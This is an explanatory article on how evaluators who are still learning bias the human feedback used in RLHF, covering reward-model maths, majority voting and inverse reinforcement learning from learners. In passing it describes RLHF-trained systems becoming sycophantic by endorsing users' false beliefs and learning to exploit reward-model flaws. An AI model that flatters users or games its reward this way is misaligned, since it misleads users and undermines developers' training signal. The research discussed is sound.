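# Bias in human feedback to AI systems when the evaluator is still learning

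## What training from human feedback assumes about the evaluator

Developers train many AI systems on human judgement. People label examples, rate a system's outputs or pick the better of two, and the developers then adjust the system to produce more of what those people favoured. An evaluator is anyone whose judgements go into this process, and an annotator is an evaluator who labels data as a job. The usual training methods treat an evaluator's judgement as fixed from the first label to the last. But evaluators often learn as they go, and a person who has misunderstood something repeats the same mistake until they learn better, rather than making scattered mistakes.

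In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of simulated robots and Atari games. The written instructions for one robot, a single jointed leg called the Hopper, were to judge clips first by movement to the right and to use height only as a tiebreaker. The experiment used 700 human comparisons per robot, and contractors usually took three to five seconds for each. A hypothetical new contractor might skim the instructions and think that the highest jump wins. She could judge 300 pairs in about twenty minutes before rereading the instructions and seeing her mistake, then judge the remaining 400 correctly. Her data would not show when she came to understand the task, and all 700 judgements would be treated the same way in training.

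### From a judgement to a trained system

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets that reward from people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, and its method became the standard one for language models.

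The researchers first had about 40 contractors write good answers to a range of prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into preference comparisons, judgements that one output is better than another, so four ranked answers yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally they trained the language model to write answers that score well on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates the contractors' judgements, and with enough training the language model will learn to write answers that score well for bad reasons.

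In that last step, the reward model did all the scoring, on about 31,000 prompts, so any consistent error it had learned from the contractors would have biased the training.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. AI systems also make some of the comparisons that people used to make, though Lambert says outsiders don't know what share. Developers still use human comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that crowd workers do to improve its models.

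Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. Most reward models borrow theirs from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the scores of outputs A and B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that an annotator will pick A 73% of the time. A gap of 3 raises that to 95%, and no gap lowers it to 50%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other.

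Fitting a reward model uses the formula in reverse, to estimate scores from annotators' choices. If annotators picked the first answer in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting scores are about 1 apart. In practice, each label adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice, and training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 for a label that favours the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 for a label that favours the other. These penalties are the same whether the label came from an annotator's first hour or their hundredth.

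### The Boltzmann rule and inverse reinforcement learning

The Bradley–Terry formula is a special case of a more general rule, which takes its name from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann and covers any number of options:

P(choosing option c) = e^(β × reward of c) / (the sum of e^(β × reward) over all the options)

A person who follows this rule is Boltzmann-rational. They choose better options more often than worse ones, and β sets how reliably they do so. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that a β of zero means choosing at random, while a very large β means almost always choosing the best option. With two options and a β of 1, the rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. For the pair of answers with a gap of 1, lowering β to 0.5 reduces the probability of choosing the better answer from 73% to 62%, and raising β to 5 increases it to 99%. The survey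 adds that β can't be determined from the labels without some outside calibration. Doubling β and halving every score leaves every prediction unchanged.

There is a decent argument for the Boltzmann rule. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that if we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average, the rule is the description that assumes nothing further about how they choose. A larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β.

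According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard approach fixes one β for the overall noise in the feedback. This can represent how erratic a person's choices are, but not a consistent error in one direction. For any β above zero, the model treats the better option as the more likely choice, whereas the Hopper contractor, in her first twenty minutes, reliably picked the worse robot whenever height and distance favored different clips. A well-chosen β still limits the damage. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a fitted β can approximate many systematic biases, and that setting β too high is particularly harmful. But a lower β helps by giving less weight to all of the person's feedback, including the correct judgments.

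Actions, like comparisons, are evidence of what someone wants. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of a person's actions and looks for a reward function, a scoring of actions and outcomes, that would make those actions sensible. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure as a loop. The algorithm estimates a reward function, trains a system on it, compares the system's behaviour with the person's, and revises the estimate until the two are close. Inferring goals from actions requires a behavioural model, a rule for how someone with given goals would act. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) names Boltzmann rationality as one of the most common. (Here the "reward" in the formula is the total the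 person can expect to collect after taking an action.) A driver who takes the long way to work every morning presumably likes something about that route if she knows the roads, but if she moved to town last week, she may not know that a shorter one exists. Using a wrong behavioural model, such as one that treats a newcomer as an expert, is called misspecification.

### The assumption of a person who stays the same

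Reward modelling and inverse reinforcement learning both infer what people want from what they do. In their standard forms, both assume that a person's policy, meaning their rule for choosing in each situation, does not change over time. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) calls this assumption stationarity. Stationarity allows for random mistakes but not for a person getting better at choosing.

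RLHF assumes stationarity by modelling every label as the product of a single hidden reward function. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) writes out that function and lists ways real people violate it. A person may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and different annotators may want different things. Both problems would exist even if no one's judgement changed over time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sometimes gives each annotator a separate reward function, indexed by person but not by time.

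Lambert traces the assumption of a fixed reward to the origins of reinforcement learning in control engineering, where a reward might be the energy a machine saved and the same action in the same state always earned the same amount. Human preferences, he writes, "constantly drift". Christiano and colleagues chose their algorithms partly because the learned reward would change during training, but they assumed a fixed 10% chance that a human would answer at random, on the grounds that raters have "a constant probability of making an error".

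Assuming stationarity does no harm if evaluators finish learning before data collection begins, and developers try to make sure they do. Ouyang and colleagues screened their candidates, trained the ones they hired, and answered questions in a shared chat room. Lambert describes a typical six-week contract with a data vendor, where the first weeks are partly for calibration and teams expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. How well such measures work depends on what evaluators have to learn, because people can learn some things only by judging.

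### What an evaluator may still be learning

An evaluator who knows exactly what counts as good may still fail to recognise it if they don't understand how the task works. Christiano and colleagues told contractors on the Atari games to play for five minutes before giving feedback, because a short clip often gives little idea of what a game is about. In Seaquest, the player's submarine has to come up for air, and someone who has never played could easily mistake this for a retreat and vote against it. People who demonstrate a task have the same trouble. Giles and Chan describe someone who gets quicker at showing a robot what to do as they learn how the robot and its surroundings behave.

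The Hopper contractor had trouble with the criteria, although she could see clearly what the robot was doing. Giles and Chan also mention this kind of problem, in which a labeller understands the instructions only after seeing more examples. Learning the criteria is harder when the people in charge are still working them out. Ouyang and colleagues report that their instructions "evolved over the course of the project", partly because the researchers came to understand better what they wanted to measure. They also told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so anyone who worked on both had to relearn the order of priorities. Grading can also change a person's idea of a good answer, which researchers call criteria drift.

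People may also be learning what they themselves want. Giles and Chan give the example of a listener who can't tell how much they enjoy a genre of music until they have tried it. The listener has no instructions to consult, and a thumbs-down on the first jazz record may be an honest report. If it is a mistake, the listener has wrongly predicted their own taste. This kind of learning probably matters more for ordinary users whose ratings and clicks go into training than for annotators, who apply someone else's criteria.

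### Other reasons for feedback to change

Feedback can also change for reasons other than learning, most obviously fatigue. Fatigue makes later labels less reliable, which is roughly the opposite of learning's effect. A tired annotator may make more careless mistakes, or may fall back on a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, which skews the errors in one direction.

Stress might have a similar effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that sustained strain at work could shift what annotators reward, and that people under the same conditions could shift together. Most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less comes from ranking answers. Preference datasets also rarely record time on task, breaks or workload, so the idea is hard to check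 after the fact.

An annotator's ratings sometimes change because the AI system has changed. RLHF can run in rounds, with annotators comparing answers from the newest version of the model, and Ouyang and colleagues collected part of their data this way. If the answers improve, average ratings rise even though the annotator's standards stay the same. An annotator may also start to mark down a phrase they liked in the first version because it now appears too often.

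An evaluator's values themselves can also change. An annotator who becomes a parent may start to judge advice about children more strictly. Her earlier labels were right for the values she held then, so better measurement can't settle which set of labels a developer should follow. It is hard, even for her, to distinguish such a change from finding out what she wanted all along.

An evaluator's labels may change because the evaluator has learned, is tired, or is seeing newer and better answers, and the labels alone may not show which. It is useful to show people the same items again after a gap and measure intra-annotator agreement, the extent to which a person gives the same labels the second time. Because the items haven't changed, low agreement can't be the result of better answers, though it could still come from either learning or tiredness. Inter-annotator agreement measures the extent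 to which different people give the same labels to the same items, and Ouyang and colleagues put it at about 73% for the labellers who produced their training data. That figure is a poor guide to shared misunderstandings, because agreement also rises when everyone misreads a sentence in the same way.

### Noise and bias

How much these errors matter for training depends largely on whether they cancel out. Christiano's contractors could answer with the arrow keys. Suppose a careful contractor hits the wrong key once in every twenty comparisons, regardless of what is on the screen. Over 1,000 clear-cut pairs, she gets about 950 right, and the better robots still score clearly higher. Her slips make the score gaps look somewhat smaller than they are, but the 10% allowance for random answers corrects for exactly this error rate, since half of all random answers are right by chance. Such slips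 are noise, meaning error that averages out over many labels.

The contractor who thinks that height comes first is a different problem. When the higher robot also moved further right, her mistake doesn't show in her label. When it didn't, she gets nearly every pair wrong, always in favour of height. Her error is a bias, so another 1,000 comparisons from her would only give a more precise estimate of a preference that nobody at the laboratory holds. Hiring more people doesn't help if they misread the same line. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that averaging can fail to remove a persistent shift in one direction even when every annotator works independently.

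Unlike a permanently biased evaluator, a learner eventually stops adding biased labels. But the 300 early labels remain in the dataset, and a reward model fitted to early and late labels together learns partly from each.

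## How early mistakes become bias in a reward model

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write down a formula for what a reward model learns when an evaluator's judgement changes during data collection. Let an evaluator's scores for answers A and B depend on a state s, which covers whatever affects their judgement at that moment. In each state they choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, using that state's scores, which gives a probability P_s of picking A. Training works from the average over all the states in the data:

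P_pooled = the sum over states of (share of labels made in state s × P_s)

Training then sets the gap between the reward model's scores for A and B to ln(P_pooled / (1 − P_pooled)), the value that best predicts the pooled labels.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as part of their hypothesis about stress, but the algebra works for any state, including "hasn't understood the instructions yet". With only two states, novice and trained, it reduces to

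P_pooled = p + f × δ

where p is the rate at which trained evaluators pick A, f is the share of labels that come from novices, and δ is the novices' rate minus the trained rate. The total number of labels doesn't appear in the formula, which is why collecting more of them need not help.

### A correct answer and a polished one

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A user asks a factual question. Answer A is correct and plainly written, while answer B is well organised, confident and wrong. Novices can't yet spot the error and pick A 30% of the time. Trained evaluators pick A 90% of the time. If novices supply 80% of the labels, the pooled rate for A is

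0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90% = 42%

The reward model therefore scores B 0.32 higher than A. With labels from trained evaluators alone, it would have scored A 2.20 higher than B. The ranking flips once novices supply more than two thirds of the labels, because at exactly two thirds the pooled labels are split evenly between A and B.

With 100 labels, the observed rate would typically fall within about five points of 42%, so A might still get most of the labels by luck. With 10,000 labels, it would typically fall within half a point, and the reward model would almost certainly rank the wrong answer first.

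The share of labels that come from novices depends on how long workers stay. If each worker needs 80 comparisons to learn to catch this kind of error and leaves after 100, novices supply 80% of the labels, no matter how long the project runs or how many workers it hires on the same terms.

Answers like B do cause problems in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data, along with annotators whose labels change over time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and AI evaluators favoured structured responses 89.5% of the time in its tests, and examines the reward models' training data for the cause. Neither work separates novices from trained evaluators, so the 30% figure remains an assumption.

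### More than two answers

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies a broader version of the problem. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. One of its examples is the date of the comparison. An evaluator's stage of learning also fits the definition.

A reward model trained on such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average rate at which it wins against the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof. At the best fit, the reward model's predicted average win rate for each answer must equal its actual rate, because otherwise raising or lowering that answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score gives the same order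 as ranking them by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

This matters because other answers can change the ranking of A and B. Add an answer C that is plain and also wrong. Novices can't tell A from C and choose between them at random, but they pick the polished B over C 95% of the time. Trained evaluators pick A over C 95% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Now let novices supply 60% of the labels, which is below the two-thirds threshold:

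| Pooled comparison | Rate |
|---|---|
| A beats B | 54% |
| A beats C | 68% |
| B beats C | 89% |

A wins 61% of its comparisons on average and B wins 67.5%, so the reward model ranks B first even though most people who compared A with B directly chose A. This result comes from averaging the choices of two kinds of evaluator, and a single evaluator who followed the Bradley–Terry formula with fixed scores could not produce it. The share of novices needed to reverse a ranking therefore depends partly on which other answers are in the dataset.

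### Why a majority vote can make it worse

An obvious remedy is to have several people judge each pair and keep the majority's choice. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many prominent projects do this before fitting the reward model.

The argument for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved in 1785 that a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided the members judge independently and each is right more than half the time. A majority of three trained evaluators would choose A 97.2% of the time, up from 90% for one. But a majority of three novices would choose A only 21.6% of the time, less often than one novice alone. With five novices the figure falls to 16%, and with eleven to 8%. Panels of three drawn at random from the mixed pool would choose A 38% of the time, down from 42% for single evaluators.

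The novices in this calculation judge independently, but they fail Condorcet's other condition because each is more often wrong than right on this pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that people can be reliable across a broad range of questions and still be wrong more often than not on a particular kind of confusing question. A novice could pass a general screening test with 80% accuracy and still wrongly prefer answer B.

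Real annotators also make correlated errors because they share instructions and training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. In their model, this correlation makes the estimate of the pooled rate less precise but does not change the average shift, f × δ.

Checking annotators against one another has a related weakness. In a team of novices, the first person to learn to spot the error will start to disagree with everyone else, and a project that drops annotators with low agreement might drop her.

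### Why the order of the work matters

Later labels can offset early mistakes. Suppose 800 labels come from novices and 9,200 from trained evaluators. The pooled rate for A rises to 85%, and A leads by 1.75, fairly close to the 2.20 it would lead by if all the labels came from trained evaluators.

But this calculation assumes that novices and trained evaluators judged the same mix of comparisons. Suppose the project began with tax questions, so that all 800 novice labels are about tax and the other 9,200 labels cover everything else. In every topic, the choice is between a plain correct answer and a polished wrong one. Evaluators pick the correct answer 90% of the time outside tax but only 30% of the time within it. The rate across the whole dataset is still 85%, so an overall accuracy figure wouldn't reveal the problem. If the same people had judged the same questions in random order, the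 rate would have been near 85% in every topic.

A reward model might partly correct this by generalising. If labels on 20 other topics favour correct answers over polished ones, the model may apply the same pattern to tax. It could also carry some of the error in the tax labels into accounting.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a different setting in which a good average hid errors. Automated tests rewarded AI-written programs and sometimes passed wrong ones. Training didn't make these wrong programs more common on average, but close to half of the mistaken reward went to real bugs, concentrated on tasks that could be identified in advance.

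Early mistakes can be concentrated on one version of the AI system, just as they can on one topic. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of RLHF, with fresh comparisons in each. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. But a large, unchanging reward model labelled the comparisons in place of people. If human evaluators learn between rounds, pooling combines novices' labels on the first version's answers with better labels on later versions' answers. The later labels may do little to correct the earlier ones, because they concern different answers.

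Early errors can also affect which answers evaluators see. If the first reward model gives polished answers higher scores, training on it may produce a system that seldom writes plain, correct answers like A, so evaluators who have since learned better will get few chances to vote for one. Wolf and colleagues found a loosely similar problem even with their fixed judge. When they continued training from an earlier round's system instead of starting afresh, the system often failed to recover from having learned to exploit flaws in the first reward model.

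### How training amplifies a small error

A lead of 0.32 for the wrong answer sounds minor. If a system simply copied the pooled preference, it would give B 58% of the time. But training on a reward model pushes the system towards whatever scores higher, and the ideal result of that step has a known formula:

new frequency of an answer ∝ old frequency × e^(k × score)

Here k measures how hard training pushes, and it is larger when the penalty for moving away from the starting point is weaker. If the system initially gives A and B equally often, after training it gives B 58% of the time with a k of 1, 83% with a k of 5 and 96% with a k of 10. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a much smaller bias, in which shifted judgements raise the pooled rate for one of two equally good answers from 50% to 53%. The resulting gap is only 0.12, but with a k of 10 the system would give the favoured answer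 77% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that with no penalty, a 51 to 49 split among labellers would lead to a system that gives the majority's answer every time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when RLHF makes a whole type of behaviour more common, rather than a single answer. They study sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. In their analysis, the system is sampled many times on one prompt before RLHF, and each answer is given a weight, e^(k × score). Training makes sycophancy more common on that prompt exactly when endorsement and weight have a positive covariance, meaning that the answers that endorse the belief have a higher average weight than those that don't. When training optimises only weakly for the score, sycophancy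 increases if the endorsing answers have a higher average score than the correcting ones. When it optimises strongly, a few endorsing answers with extremely high scores can be enough to increase sycophancy, even if the correcting answers score higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the difference in scores back to the labels. If the reward model can fit people's preferences exactly, it gives endorsing answers a higher average score when evaluators lean towards them over correcting answers. This lean is an average of log-odds, so a few overwhelming wins for correcting answers can outweigh many narrow losses. Evaluators might lean towards endorsing answers because they share the user's misconception and favour the answer that matches it, as a novice easily could.

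To see how common the problem is, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then generated 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it for each prompt. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher and reduced it on the rest.

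The experiment is good evidence that optimisation magnifies a reward model's bias, whatever its direction, but it doesn't show that evaluators' early mistakes caused the bias. The theory describes idealised training, and it implies that training has little to amplify if the system almost never produces the bad behaviour to begin with.

### A corrected mistake or a change of values

The arithmetic so far assumes that the trained evaluator's judgement is correct. That assumption is reasonable when the answers can be checked against facts, but a record of labels can't establish that it is true.

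Suppose an evaluator compares answer A with answer B, which is more polished but wrong. She gives each answer up to 3.04 points for correctness, depending on how likely she thinks it is to be correct, and 0.85 points for polish. In January she believes both answers are correct, so B leads by 0.85 points and she picks A 30% of the time. By June she has learned that B is wrong, so A leads by 2.19 points and she picks it 90% of the time.

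Now suppose she knew all along that B was wrong. In January she was judging presentation and gave correctness no weight, so B led by 0.85 points. By June she had come to care about correctness and gave it 3.04 points, so A led by 2.19, as before.

Every label has the same probability whether she was mistaken in January or her values later changed, so no number of comparisons between A and B could favour one explanation over the other. But she would presumably want the developer to discard the January labels if they were mistakes, and not necessarily if they recorded her values at the time. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) give less weight to old labels, which favours her June judgement in either case.

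Different comparisons could help. In January the developer could have shown the evaluator two equally polished answers, one with an error she was certain to notice. If she cared about correctness, she would have picked the one without the error. But this test only works if the developer knows what she noticed, and the developer has to learn that from something other than her choices.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain that reward learning generally confuses what people believe with what they want, so a weak chess player may appear to be trying to lose. They also show that even a complete description of how someone's evaluations change may not settle which ones to follow. In one example, Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he comes to believe them and wants more. In another,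 Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once it does, she has more energy and is glad of the nudges. The two cases are mathematically identical. Many people would side with the earlier Bob and the later Diana, so a rule based only on the mathematics must get one of them wrong.

Carroll and colleagues concede that the argument depends partly on how much the model leaves out, since a fuller description of Bob and Diana would tell them apart. But they doubt, reasonably, that developers could collect all the relevant information in practice.

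### When early mistakes do little harm

Early mistakes matter much less if they don't lean towards the wrong answer. Suppose novices are unreliable but still pick A 70% of the time. With 80% of the labels from novices, the pooled rate is 74% and A leads by 1.05. That lead is too small, but the ranking is correct, as it would be for any mix of novices and trained evaluators. The ranking also stays correct with many answers, as long as novices would rank them in the same order as trained evaluators and only choose less consistently.

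Research on random errors is fairly reassuring. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a large reward model as the judge and trained smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The improvement from optimising against the smaller models grew roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the logarithm of the number of comparisons and the distance that training may move the system. The pattern held when they added random noise to the labels. The judge never changed, as in the simulations by Wolf and colleagues.

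Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled training on feedback that marks single answers as right or wrong. If correct answers get approval more often than wrong ones, errors in the feedback slow training down but don't change where it ends up. If wrong answers get approval more often, training drives the system towards them. In experiments on Python programming, accuracy rose or fell with training as the model predicted. An evaluator who approves of polished errors would at first push training towards wrong answers, then reverse its direction once they had learned enough to approve correct answers more often.

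The other remedy is to collect enough later labels on the same comparisons to outweigh the early ones. In the example, 800 novice labels need just over 400 trained ones to put A ahead of B. Bringing the pooled rate to within one point of the trained evaluators' 90% takes about 47,200. How many are worth collecting depends on what else the reward model weighs against correctness, since if the correct answer's lead is too small, it could disappear when the wrong answer is also friendlier or longer.

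To correct the system, later labels must also arrive while it still gives correct answers some of the time. In the model Rad and colleagues use, training can only make existing kinds of answer more or less common, so a system that has stopped producing correct answers won't start again, however good the feedback becomes.

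## Inferring the goals of a person who is still learning

Mixing a novice's labels with an expert's does harm partly because the usual methods treat all the labels as coming from one unchanging judge. If an observer knows that a person is learning, and has some idea how, the person's early behaviour can become useful evidence of their goals. Researchers have mostly studied this in inverse reinforcement learning, with an observer who watches the person act but doesn't take part. A system that also acts for the person, as in the assistive bandit problem, affects what the person can learn.

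### A change in behaviour as evidence

Giles and Chan start with a choice between two actions, such as pressing one of two buttons on a vending machine. Button A usually gives an apple and button B usually gives a banana, but with probability ε the machine gives the other fruit. The observer sees which button a person presses and which fruit comes out, and tries to infer which fruit the person likes.

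Suppose ε is 0.5, so each button gives each fruit half the time. An expert knows that the buttons make no difference and presses them at random, so the observer learns nothing about the expert's taste, however long they watch. A learner doesn't know this yet. Giles and Chan's learner estimates each button's payoff by averaging the payoffs it has given so far, starting from zero, and then chooses by the Boltzmann rule.

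To put numbers on this, let the person's favourite fruit be worth 1 and the other fruit −1, with a β of 1. The observer begins by giving each preference a 50% chance. The learner's first press is random, so it reveals nothing. Say she presses A and gets an apple. If she likes apples, her estimate for A rises to 1 while B stays at 0, and she will press A again with a probability of 73%. If she likes bananas, her estimate for A falls to −1 and the probability is only 27%. She presses A again, so the observer updates:

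P(likes apples) = (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 73%

If A brings another apple and she presses it a third time, the probability rises to 88%. If A brings a banana on the second press instead, her average for A returns to zero whichever fruit she likes, so her third press is no evidence of her preference.

The learner is wrong about the machine, since pressing A again won't bring her more apples. But the observer knows what she has just seen, and her reaction to it shows whether she was pleased. This evidence runs out as she keeps pressing, because her averages for both buttons drift towards zero and she ends up choosing at random, like the expert.

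When the buttons work properly, the observer learns more from the expert. With an ε of 0.1, an expert who likes apples presses A 83% of the time from the first press. The learner's first press is random, and her second favours one button by only 73% to 27%. Giles and Chan calculated how much the observer learns from two presses and found that, in general, experts reveal more when ε is small and learners reveal more when it is large.

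An observer who mistakes a learner for an expert can misread her preferences. Suppose someone using the same machine, with ε still at 0.1, likes bananas but happens to press A, gets an apple, and switches to B. An observer who assumes she is an expert is 83% confident after the first press that she likes apples, then returns to 50% because the second press cancels the first. An observer who models her learning ignores the first press and becomes 73% confident from the switch that she likes bananas.

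### How much the model of learning matters

To try this in a more complex setting, Giles and Chan simulated someone crossing a slippery five-by-five grid with one hole and two squares that give a reward. Each reward could be worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, which makes 25 possible reward functions. The observer initially gave each one a probability of 4%. The simulated learner used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each move. Giles and Chan ran each comparison 150 times and let the observer see 181 trips across the grid, which they call trajectories.

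An observer who treated the learner as an expert barely improved on the 4% starting point, even after all 181 trajectories. The opposite mistake, treating an expert as a learner, was about as harmful. Giles and Chan also looked at what the observer would conclude from each trajectory on its own. The earliest trajectories led to the worst conclusions, and later ones led to better conclusions as the learner came to behave like the expert the observer expected. They take this as support for letting people practise before data collection begins.

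The observer did much better with a roughly correct model of learning. Giles and Chan used a family of learning rules that differ in one setting, λ. When λ is 0, the learner judges a move by the immediate reward plus her own estimate of what the next square is worth. When it is 1, she judges the move by all the reward that actually followed on that trip. When the learner's λ was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%, five times the starting point, which still left up to 80% spread over the other 24 possibilities. Only the worst mismatches between the assumed and true λ gave results about as bad as ignoring the learning.

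With the right model, whether learners revealed more than experts depended on how reliably they chose. The learner could be more informative at a β of 2, where choices are fairly noisy, but the expert was more informative at a β of 10. Giles and Chan also generated small environments at random and found that each of the learner's trajectories revealed less than the expert's, but the learner's total over 200 trajectories was higher. Their explanation is that an expert keeps answering one very informative question, what the best course of action is, while a learner answers many smaller questions about whether she liked what just happened.

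Some of the simulated learners revealed the most about their goals early on, because they had few past experiences and the observer could more easily tell which one had changed their behaviour. Early data can therefore be the best part of a record for an observer who models learning, even when it is the worst part for one who assumes expertise.

People with fixed biases can also be more informative than people without them. In *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), an observer watches a simulated driver merge into traffic and tries to infer which of four reward functions she has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so the observer learns almost nothing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead will leave the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed, and watching her removes about half of the observer's uncertainty. But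 the observer has to know that she is short-sighted. An observer that treated biased people as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour entirely. Here too, an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed noise.

It is uncertain how accurate the model of a person needs to be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny error in the model can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. Their proof relies on a contrived person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions the observer recorded. They also prove that, under a certain condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so improving the model lowers the limit on that expected error. Loosely, the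 condition is that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less likely to choose it. Most people choosing between chocolate and vanilla will meet it, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where it fails. Their theory covers people whose way of choosing is fixed, so it doesn't directly show how accurate a model of learning has to be.

### Assuming that people improve

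An observer who does not know how a person learns may still assume that the person is improving. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, illustrate this with two friends, Alice and Bob. Alice's grandfather teaches her a Japanese board game, and Bob, who speaks no Japanese, watches her practise until she can beat her grandfather. If Bob assumes that each change in Alice's play was an improvement, he may be able to work out what counts as winning and become a better player than Alice or her grandfather.

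The method compares two successive policies. Jacq and colleagues assume that Alice judges each possible move by supposing that she will go on playing in her old way afterwards. She then adopts a new policy that makes the better moves more likely, following the Boltzmann rule. Bob can therefore read off from her new policy how good she thought each move was. He also knows her old policy, which tells him how she expected to play on, so he can take out the value of what came later and keep the immediate reward. If π₁ is the old policy and π₂ the new one, the result is

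reward of move a = α × ln π₂(a) + α × γ × (expected difference between π₁ and π₂ at the next position)

Here α is 1/β, so a larger α means more random play, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The difference between the policies is their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The recovered reward may differ from the true one by bonuses for reaching certain positions, but later moves cancel these bonuses out, so the best way of playing is the same under both rewards.

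In a small grid world, an observer who knew both policies exactly recovered a reward function good enough to reach the highest possible score, 5.68, although the better of the two policies it had watched scored only 0.72. The researchers then made the test more realistic. The observer saw only samples of behaviour, assumed the wrong α, and watched learners that improved in different ways:

| How the learner improved | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
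|---|---|---|
| As the method assumes | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration, a related algorithm | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than every learner except the Q-learner, where the gap was smaller than the variation between runs.

Jacq and colleagues also tried the method on simulated robots, and trained a new robot on the reward that the observer had inferred. On a scale where 0 is the first behaviour the observer saw and 1 is the last, the new robot scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three tasks. On the fourth it scored −0.99, worse than the first behaviour. The fourth task used the Hopper, the one-legged robot that Christiano's contractors had judged. The Hopper often falls over early in training, and the researchers suspect that the observer mistook lying on the ground for one of the learner's goals.

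In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) object that people don't always improve from one attempt to the next. They assume instead that learners adjust their behaviour in whichever direction looks best locally, even if a particular step makes things worse. The observer looks for the reward function that best explains the learner's successive adjustments. In a grid world, this method recovered the rewards of four kinds of learner, including some that didn't learn in the assumed way, while the method of Jacq and colleagues failed on one of the four. It also worked on the Hopper, but Ramponi and colleagues told their observer in advance that the reward depended only on how far the Hopper moved and how much effort it used. The competing method had the harder problem of learning a reward function with a neural network.

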